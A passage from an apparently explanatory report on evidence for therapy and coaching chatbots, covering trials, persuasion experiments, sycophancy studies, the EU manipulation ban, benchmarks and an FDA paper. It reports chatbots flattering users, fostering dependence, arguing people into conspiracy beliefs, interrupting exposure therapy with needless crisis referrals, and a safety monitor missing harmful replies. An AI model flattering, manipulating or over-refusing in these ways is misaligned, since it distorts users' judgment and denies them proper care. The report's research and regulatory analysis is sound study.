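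The committee wanted still more evidence for anyone aged 21 or under. Members asked for large, well-controlled trials involving child mental health specialists, with versions of the device for each stage of development and clinicians overseeing its use. They were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous product for this group. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted no autonomous therapy for minors until trials had shown it was safe and effective in adults.

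None of the trials above comes close to meeting all these requests. Therabot's developers ran its trial themselves and used a waitlist as the comparison. The Kai trial had a human-led comparison, but its lead author works for Kai's maker. Kuta and colleagues tested a plausible rival product, but for only three weeks and in people outside psychiatric treatment. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, also told the committee that if a chatbot starts using a new therapeutic strategy, researchers should test that strategy in a separate trial. This requirement will be particularly hard to meet for generative systems, because a language model can improvise a new strategy in any conversation. A developer would have to either restrict what the model does or watch it closely.

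### Why trials miss rare harms

Kuta and colleagues assigned 104 people to a chatbot in their trial and reported no adverse events. A group of that size can only rule out fairly common harms, so rarer harms remain possible.

If a chatbot seriously harms a proportion $p$ of its users, the chance that a trial with $n$ users includes no such case is $(1-p)^n$. With 100 users and a true rate of 3 percent, that chance is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5 percent. A researcher who sees no cases among 100 users can therefore be reasonably confident that the rate is below 3 percent, but not that it is much lower. If a million people used the chatbot, a rate of 3 percent would mean 30,000 people seriously harmed.

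Setting the chance at 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives the approximation $3/n$, the same rule that applied to Motivista. Larger trials help only slowly:

| Users with no case of a harm | Highest plausible rate | People harmed per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 336 (the size of the Kai group) | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Many of the relevant harms also happen to people who don't use chatbots, which makes them harder to detect. If 1 percent of depressed people attempt suicide over some period and a chatbot doubles that to 2 percent, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding the difference. That is more than four times as many people as in the whole Kai trial.

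These calculations assume that trial participants are as vulnerable as later users and that researchers notice every harm. Trials that exclude suicidal or psychotic people don't meet the first assumption. Yesil describes safety reporting in the 20 generative trials as minimal, with little follow-up beyond three months, so researchers may have missed harms. When staff rightly intervene in a conversation that goes wrong, they also prevent some harms that the trial would otherwise have counted, so the recorded rate applies only to a supervised chatbot.

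The same arithmetic limits estimates of the false-negative rate that the FDA's advisers asked for, and the numbers are even smaller because the estimate depends on how many crises occur during the trial, not how many people take part. If ten users become suicidal and the chatbot recognizes all ten, its true false-negative rate could still be about a quarter.

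## Experiments on changing beliefs outside treatment

Clinical trials of chatbots mostly measure symptoms, so they provide little evidence of how much a chatbot changes people's beliefs. Persuasion researchers measure this directly. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot for about ten minutes, and rate the statement again. A control group usually talks with a chatbot about something unrelated, which controls for attention and novelty better than a waitlist does. The participants took part for a survey fee rather than for help, and none of the experiments below tested a product sold for therapy or coaching. These experiments are still the best evidence of how much a conversation can change a belief and what affects the size of the change.

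### Conspiracy beliefs

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in *Science* with more than 2,000 people in total. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons, and an AI model then argued against those reasons. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) gives the effect sizes as 0.79 and 1.15 and reports that the effect was substantively unchanged two months later. Corrections of such beliefs usually have modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers.

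The 2026 paper repeats the experiment and tests which parts of the conversation matter. In its first study, 1,290 people had the standard conversation or a version with one feature changed.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Users told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
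| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse. A second study of 903 people added a control group. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, compared with 1.4 points in the control group. Among people who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23 percent ended on the "false" side after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5 percent in the control group. A single message written for each person had about 79 percent of the effect of the full conversation.

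The version that announced its aim matters most for regulation because it suggests that the method largely passes the rough test of still working after an honest explanation. However, the study could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so it may have missed a smaller reduction in the effect caused by the warning. Most participants also still leaned toward their theory afterwards, since the average rating in the second study fell from 80.5 to 65.9.

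### Moving people toward false beliefs

The same kind of conversation can also make people believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, randomly assigned people who were unsure about a theory to talk with a model that argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the model to lie. With a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. OpenAI's standard GPT-4o had nearly the same effects, so its safeguards made no detectable difference.

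Telling the model to use only accurate arguments helped. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. In the other conversations, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief substantially when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was told to convince.

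The users didn't notice anything wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the honest model's and said it gave them more new information. It also increased their trust in AI more. This supports the view that user satisfaction is weak evidence about a chatbot that changes beliefs. An immediate correction left people believing the theory less than when they started. But the researchers knew which conversations needed correcting, and they could check claims about chemtrails against the evidence. The beliefs at issue in therapy often can't be checked that way.

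### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of political persuasion, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 policy issues. It compared several ways to make a model more persuasive, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 percentage points toward the assigned position.

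A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, a smaller gain than many people had feared. Tailoring the arguments with information about the user added less than half a point on average, perhaps because a conversation already lets the model respond to what the user says. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade the user most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model.

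Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Models pushed to produce more facts may run out of true ones and start making false claims. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling another model to make things up produced more of them without making it significantly more persuasive.

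A developer can also change how persuasive and accurate a model is without announcing a new product. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The gain in persuasiveness is larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. This strengthens the case for tying evidence to a specific version, and a regulator would also want to know what the developer trained that version to maximize. A developer that trains a coaching chatbot on whichever replies users agree with is doing something close to the reply-selection experiment.

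Newer models persuade better than skilled people, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters later received coaching, and the AI lost its advantage over them when the researchers limited it to replies of human length and speed. This limit reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

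This seems to conflict with the conspiracy study, where halving the length of replies did not detectably reduce persuasion. But that change removed only about a third of the claims, and the study was too small to detect a loss of four points. Limiting the speed and length of replies may therefore be a usable safeguard, though the limits would have to be severe and would weaken good arguments as well as bad ones. Users are a poor safeguard, because the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

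### From beliefs to behavior

Coaching chatbots are meant to change behavior, and a change in belief is a poor predictor of a change in behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. It also increased donations to the organizations behind the petitions.

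The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with so few combinations the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5. But the second experiment found the same pattern. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies added 23.7.

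Planning of this kind is standard in coaching. The conversations also changed behavior mostly among people who already supported the cause, and coaching clients likewise usually want to change before they start. A coaching chatbot might therefore get people to act without changing their beliefs much. If its maker claims that users will exercise more, a survey of their attitudes to exercise could miss a real increase or wrongly indicate one.

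Signing a petition takes a minute, and the participants were already taking a paid survey. The same limitation applies to the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. These decisions involved real money, but they were not made in a field trial, where people would come across the chatbot in ordinary life and could ignore it.

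### How long the changes last

| Experiment | Effect right after the conversation | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs, 2024 | Effect sizes of 0.79 and 1.15 | No substantive change after 2 months |
| Political attitudes, 2025 (GPT-4o) | About 9 to 12 points, depending on the version | 36 to 42 percent of the effect left after 1 month |
| Political attitudes, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
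| Donations, 2026 | 21 pence of £1 | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |

Political attitudes mostly returned to where they had started, while conspiracy beliefs remained weaker for as long as researchers measured them. Nobody has shown why, but it may be because people often hear new arguments about taxes and seldom hear new ones for a faked moon landing. A regulator therefore can't assume that effects fade at a standard rate and would have to ask for follow-up on the particular belief that a chatbot is meant to change.

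The decay of these effects is also less reassuring for a product that people use every day. The experiments measured the effects of one conversation or a few. Daily conversations with a chatbot might sustain a belief that would otherwise fade within months.

### Flattery and judgment

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

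The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses higher and were more willing to use it again. The later version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

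Other experiments had similar results. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, in which sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. People saw those chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them as highly biased. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot hindered them and inflated their confidence as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

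Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a different result by including people who didn't use AI. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than similarly divided people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the reverse. A version told to flatter more brought people together less, but still didn't push them apart.

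Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that didn't flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. A flattering chatbot can be worse than a franker one and still better than deciding alone, because even a biased adviser may mention something the user had missed. The topics also differ. A chatbot can supply facts about an investment problem, but it gets only one side of a quarrel. Therapy and coaching often deal with quarrels, so the results of Cheng and colleagues are probably more relevant to them, but those results can't show whether users would have judged the conflict better without AI.

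### Loneliness and dependence over several weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI report a four-week experiment on heavier use. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

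The random assignments had small effects. Personal conversations, which are the closest to coaching, left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did (0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) but also less dependent on the chatbot. People who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This is weaker evidence of harm because participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Average loneliness fell over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the fall could have had other causes, such as the season.

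Two other experiments randomized the chatbot's manner. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long comparison of AI that seeks a relationship with the user and AI that avoids one. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood in the moment, but the gain shrank with repeated use. Emotional health didn't differ between the groups, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. This is strong evidence against a large average effect within a month, although a few users could still have become badly attached.

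Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day, and others used none. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, so the chatbot seems to have changed how they saw their relationships. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three chatbot styles, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best.

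A depression questionnaire would not detect this kind of change. A maker already running a trial could measure it cheaply by asking users, at the start and the end, how satisfied they are with the people in their lives and where they would go for advice.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort behavior and cause harm. The ban applies whether a system's maker calls it a medical device or a coach, or gives it no label. A regulator must prove every element of a breach. Breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual global turnover, according to Pingen (2025).

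| Element | Evidence that could establish it |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Transcripts, the chatbot's hidden instructions, records of what its developer trained it to maximize |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort behavior, by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | An experiment comparing users' decisions with and without the technique |
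| The resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Harm reports, medical or financial records, long-term follow-up of users |

Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes wording that covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behavior. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for chatbots, which can learn to flatter from users' ratings even if no engineer asked for it. A company could still argue that a technique nobody chose is not "purposefully" manipulative.

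The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They don't bind courts, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Therapy under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission must follow them unless it can justify a departure. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* summarizes two of the guidelines' examples involving therapy chatbots. A chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products breaks a companion rule on vulnerable users. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people toward a healthier lifestyle or quitting smoking doesn't break the ban, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines also permit lawful persuasion, such as personalized recommendations that use transparent algorithms and that users can control.

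The smoking example is surprising because it allows a hidden technique if the result is good for the user. A draft of the Act would have made the user's agreement decisive in therapy. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion* quotes the draft's exemption for "approved therapeutic purposes on the basis of specific informed consent". Under the final article, the outcome matters more, so a regulator can't act against hidden influence solely because they think it is wrong in itself.

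Persuasion experiments could provide evidence about distortion. A regulator could randomly assign people to a company's chatbot or to a copy without the suspect technique, and compare what they decide. Telling some users about the technique beforehand would help show whether it depends on their not knowing about it. The warning would have to be specific, because someone who knows that a chatbot is designed to persuade them may still believe a statistic it invented.

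Harm is much harder to prove with experiments. Researchers can't ethically cause people serious harm, so they measure small changes, such as a half-point drop in willingness to apologize. Showing that these changes lead to significant harm requires evidence of what users did afterward, and usually only the company can follow them long enough to collect it.

### A coaching chatbot that works as advertised

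Suppose a company sells a coaching chatbot that helps people speak up at work. Users set a goal, the chatbot explains each exercise, and after six weeks they disagree with their managers more often. The chatbot has materially changed their behavior, which is what they paid for. It hasn't broken the ban, because it used no hidden or deceptive technique and didn't reduce users' ability to make an informed decision.

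The company then adds feigned disappointment whenever a user skips a session, and attendance rises. This is probably manipulative, and an experiment could show that it changes what users do. But the likely result is some extra practice at being assertive, which isn't significant harm by the reasoning of the smoking example, so the company could keep the feature.

In a later update, the chatbot starts agreeing with every complaint about a manager because users rate those replies highly. Some users quit without another job and fall behind on their rent. The harm may now be significant, but some of these users would have quit anyway, and the regulator can't tell which ones from individual transcripts. It would need to show that more users quit with the new version than with the old one, using records that the company holds and may never have analyzed. If the update had instead made the chatbot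 useless, the regulator would have no case, because Article 5 doesn't require a maker to show that its product helps anyone.

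## Benchmarks and simulated patients

Trials and persuasion experiments need human participants, which makes them slow and limits what researchers can ethically try. A developer can avoid both problems by writing the user's side of the conversation in advance, or by having another AI model play the user. The developer can rerun such a test whenever the chatbot changes, and can simulate the suicidal or psychotic users whom trials usually exclude. A benchmark is a fixed set of these tests, scored in a fixed way. Its main drawback is that it can't measure whether patients get better or worse, because no real patients take part.

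### How the tests work

In the simplest test, a tester sends a chatbot a scripted message, such as "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up", and checks the reply. Testers can learn little about a long conversation from one reply, so newer tests run for many turns. Some follow a script, which makes chatbots easy to compare, but the scripted user barely reacts to them. In others, a language model plays a user with a history and symptoms, which is more realistic but harder to repeat exactly.

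Graders then score the conversation with a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the chatbot mentioned a crisis line only when the risk warranted it. Clinicians usually help write the rubric, but paying them to read thousands of transcripts is expensive. Many researchers therefore use another language model as the grader and have people check a sample of its scores.

### Safety habits that interrupt therapy

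General safety training can make a chatbot worse at therapy, according to Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. They tested four models on 250 moments from synthetic sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient recounts a traumatic memory and stays with the distress to learn that it is bearable. Soothing the patient partway through works against the treatment by helping them avoid the memory.

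In one scenario, the client remembers sitting frozen in a crashed car, facing oncoming traffic. The reference answer only asks the client to rate their distress. Qwen 3.5 instead told the client that they were safe and suggested slow breathing. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and also mentioned emergency services and crisis lines.

Three AI judges scored every reply. Almost all the replies acknowledged the client's distress, but many were not what a therapist following the treatment would provide. The scores for therapeutic appropriateness, from 0 to 1, fell as the scenarios became more severe:

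| Model | Routine (12 scenarios) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The most common fault was comforting the client too early. In 274 flagged cases, models brought up crisis lines or emergency services during an exercise that didn't call for them, though Sonnet did so only twice. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a current emergency. It told a client who was recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

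The researchers also tested the models on 146 cognitive behavioral exercises about distressing thoughts. When they made 29 of these more severe, one model completed 71 percent of the task, down from 92 percent. The score for keeping safety messages from interfering fell from 0.99 to 0.61 even for Sonnet, the best model.

The transcripts show these faults, but the study is weaker evidence about their cause because it compared four finished models rather than one model with and without safety training. Sonnet's good results on exposure therapy suggest that developers can train a model to be safe without this side effect. The imminent-risk scores are also unreliable, because each comes from only 18 judgments. An AI model sorted the scenarios by severity and put the hostage memory in the imminent-risk group, which looks like the same mistake Gemini made.

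The right reply also depends on the setting. Someone who types "I'm frozen, can't move" into a general-purpose chatbot late at night may be in danger, so asking about their safety is reasonable. A therapy benchmark has to specify who the user is, what treatment they have agreed to and whether a clinician is involved before anyone can mark a reply wrong.

### When a user declines help

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). Each conversation began with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from a standard suicide risk scale. The statements ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intent to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject and sent ten lines about medieval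 history.

Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7 percent of conversations it did so in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the user's first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals. The researchers tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version always stopped sooner.

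The audit can't be used to rank the chatbots, because nobody has tested which behavior gets more people into care. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its advice to seek help, but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, whereas suicide prevention training teaches laypeople to connect the person with help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2 percent asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

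The contrast between the chatbots' first and later replies should concern regulators. Earlier benchmarks checked whether a chatbot offers a referral, and nearly all chatbots now do. None had checked what happens after a refusal, and there the chatbots' scores spanned the whole scale. Developers may be training their models to pass known tests, although the audit can't establish that. The audit also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add, so the apps could behave differently.

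Models can also become less safe during an adversarial conversation. Suhas and colleagues cite a test of 27 medical models in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 over several turns.

### Validating a safety monitor

A separate AI system can monitor a chatbot's conversations for signs of danger, but it also needs testing. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tests one such monitor, ASTRA, which consists of clinicians' instructions to a version of GPT-5. ASTRA checks a whole conversation for eight problems, four in the user's messages and four in the chatbot's. Clinicians wrote 100 test conversations and made about half of the risk behaviors subtle. Human raters then decided which problems each conversation contained.

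ASTRA identified every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. But it caught only 74 percent of the conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or responded badly to it (the confidence intervals imply 17 of 23). Missing bad replies is the more worrying error for a regulator, who needs to know when a therapy chatbot makes a crisis worse.

Bad replies would also be far rarer in ordinary use than they were in the test, so a smaller share of the monitor's alarms would be correct. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a bad reply about self-harm, and the monitor catches 74 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 74 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 7 percent of its alarms would be correct. ASTRA raised no false alarms in this category, but about 77 conversations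 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA is considering a larger role for such tests. In August 2026, its device center published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page introducing the paper, describes it as a basis for discussion, not guidance. The paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

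The proposed approach resembles how doctors qualify, and the paper cites the licensing proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. A device would first go through benchmarking, which is similar to an exam, and then clinical confirmation, which means showing that it works in realistic conditions. The FDA also asks whether closer monitoring after release could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand.

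### The risk grid

The amount of testing would depend on a device's position on a grid with two axes. One axis ranks functions by what they do, from giving information, to directing the user toward an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other ranks the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics reports several of the paper's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream on poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose carries a lot, even though both are only information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower in risk than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

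The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. An output can direct action without words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive, according to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render. The agency also asks how to rate a conversation that starts with information and drifts toward instructions. Products for patients may rank as riskier than products for clinicians because patients are less able to recognize a wrong answer, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

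On a plausible reading, the functions of a therapy chatbot and a coaching chatbot for habits would fall in these positions:

| Function | How far it directs or acts | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot explains panic attacks | Gives information | Usually limited, but severe if the user has a heart problem |
| Therapy chatbot runs a course of treatment for depression | Directs action or acts alone | Moderate to severe |
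| Therapy chatbot decides whether to send a suicidal user to emergency care | Directs action | Severe |
| Coaching chatbot suggests a walk after lunch | Directs action | Limited |
| Coaching chatbot sets a calorie target | Directs action | Limited for most users, severe for someone with an eating disorder |

Depression treatment is hard to place in the grid, which seems to assume that an output leads to a later medical action, such as taking a drug. In therapy, the conversation is the treatment. A maker could argue that its chatbot only directs the user, who decides whether to do the exercises. A regulator could reply that the chatbot acts alone because it delivers treatment with no clinician involved. The regulator's reading fits better because a patient can't review a therapeutic conversation before it affects them.

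The coaching chatbot's position on the grid may never matter, because the grid covers only medical devices and a habit coach that makes no disease claims is probably not one. Covington points out that the paper doesn't help developers decide whether their software is a device. It also doesn't explain how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes.

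### Ten elements of benchmarking

The paper proposes ten elements, from which developers would choose those relevant to a device's intended use and risk. Innolitics lists them:

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | How soon the device escalates, and whether it does so too little or too much |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, drift over long conversations, needless refusals |
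| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge and fidelity to the task | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special populations |
| Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, no premature conclusions |
| Handling numbers | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, users' overreliance on the device |
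| Reliability | Consistent results over repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Acting over several steps | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

Several of these would catch problems that a simple safety test misses. Because escalating too much counts as an error, a chatbot could lose points for the needless crisis-line referrals that Suhas and colleagues found. Testing across groups also matters. Suhas and colleagues cite Banerjee and colleagues, who found that mixing languages raised the success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards from 9 to 69 percent.

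The FDA would want developers to set the methods and passing scores in advance. But Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper never discusses how developers should specify what a generative device has to do, and passing scores are derived from that specification. The clinician's rules determine the right dose for an insulin calculator, but somebody has to decide how many times a therapy chatbot should repeat a crisis referral, and Nepal and colleagues found no evidence that could settle the number. Lenz also regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for the verification and validation that device makers already perform.

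### Clinical confirmation in a conversation

The FDA ranks its five methods of clinical confirmation by rigor and by how much they expose patients to the device. For therapy, it also matters whether the patient can respond to the chatbot.

A developer could start by giving the chatbot a patient's messages from an old therapy session and grading its reply. However, the patient's next message responds to the human therapist, so the test works for only one reply at a time. Running the chatbot alongside normal care with its output hidden has the same limitation. Trained actors can respond to the chatbot for a whole session, but they aren't depressed, so they can't show whether it relieves depression. Clinicians who review its replies to real cases can identify unsafe or clumsy ones, but they can't tell whether the patients would recover.

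A therapy chatbot would therefore probably still need the fifth method, a prospective study, with a good control group. The paper acknowledges that some of its proposed designs may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how developers should choose sample sizes.

### Files on foundation models

A company that builds a therapy chatbot on another company's foundation model may not know how the developer trained the model or when it will change, even though the model can determine when the chatbot refuses a request or inserts a safety message. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it confidential files, using an existing program for device components. The files could describe the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures, safeguards and results for different groups, and any commitment to announce updates. With the developer's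 permission, a device maker could cite the file in its application without seeing the contents.

The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and works. For therapy chatbots, the most useful part might be the promise to announce updates, because Nepal and colleagues found changes between versions in all five product lines they compared. But not many developers may choose to submit a voluntary file. The FDA's question about the files refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose", and a developer can sell the same model to wellness apps that need no FDA review.

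### What commenters told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Business groups broadly accept a risk grid but want clearer rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on each axis. The Chamber warns that if a small difference in position leads to much heavier requirements, companies will design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. It also doesn't want the grid to become a new classification system.

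The Chamber would replace tests of general "competency" with tests of specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. This is a good suggestion for therapy chatbots, since one could score well overall and still fail in a crisis. The Chamber also objects to treating products for patients as riskier, which is less convincing here. It argues that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. By that standard, a therapy chatbot that people use alone is high-risk.

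Healthcare providers mostly raised the issue of responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. A stand-alone therapy chatbot may also have no clinician to hold responsible. But makers have a financial interest in a good result, so independent graders would still be necessary.

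*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) counts patients among the commenters. Consumer advocates had already raised objections specific to therapy chatbots before the FDA's 2025 advisory committee. Public Citizen asked why people with major depression were refusing standard care, and objected to offering them a substitute for therapy instead. After the committee met, *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Singh, Vecchione and colleagues, 2025) argued that everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the FDA's ideas of intended use, benefit and risk. Benchmarks can't resolve either objection, because both concern how chatbots fit into people's lives and care.

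### Do good scores predict better outcomes?

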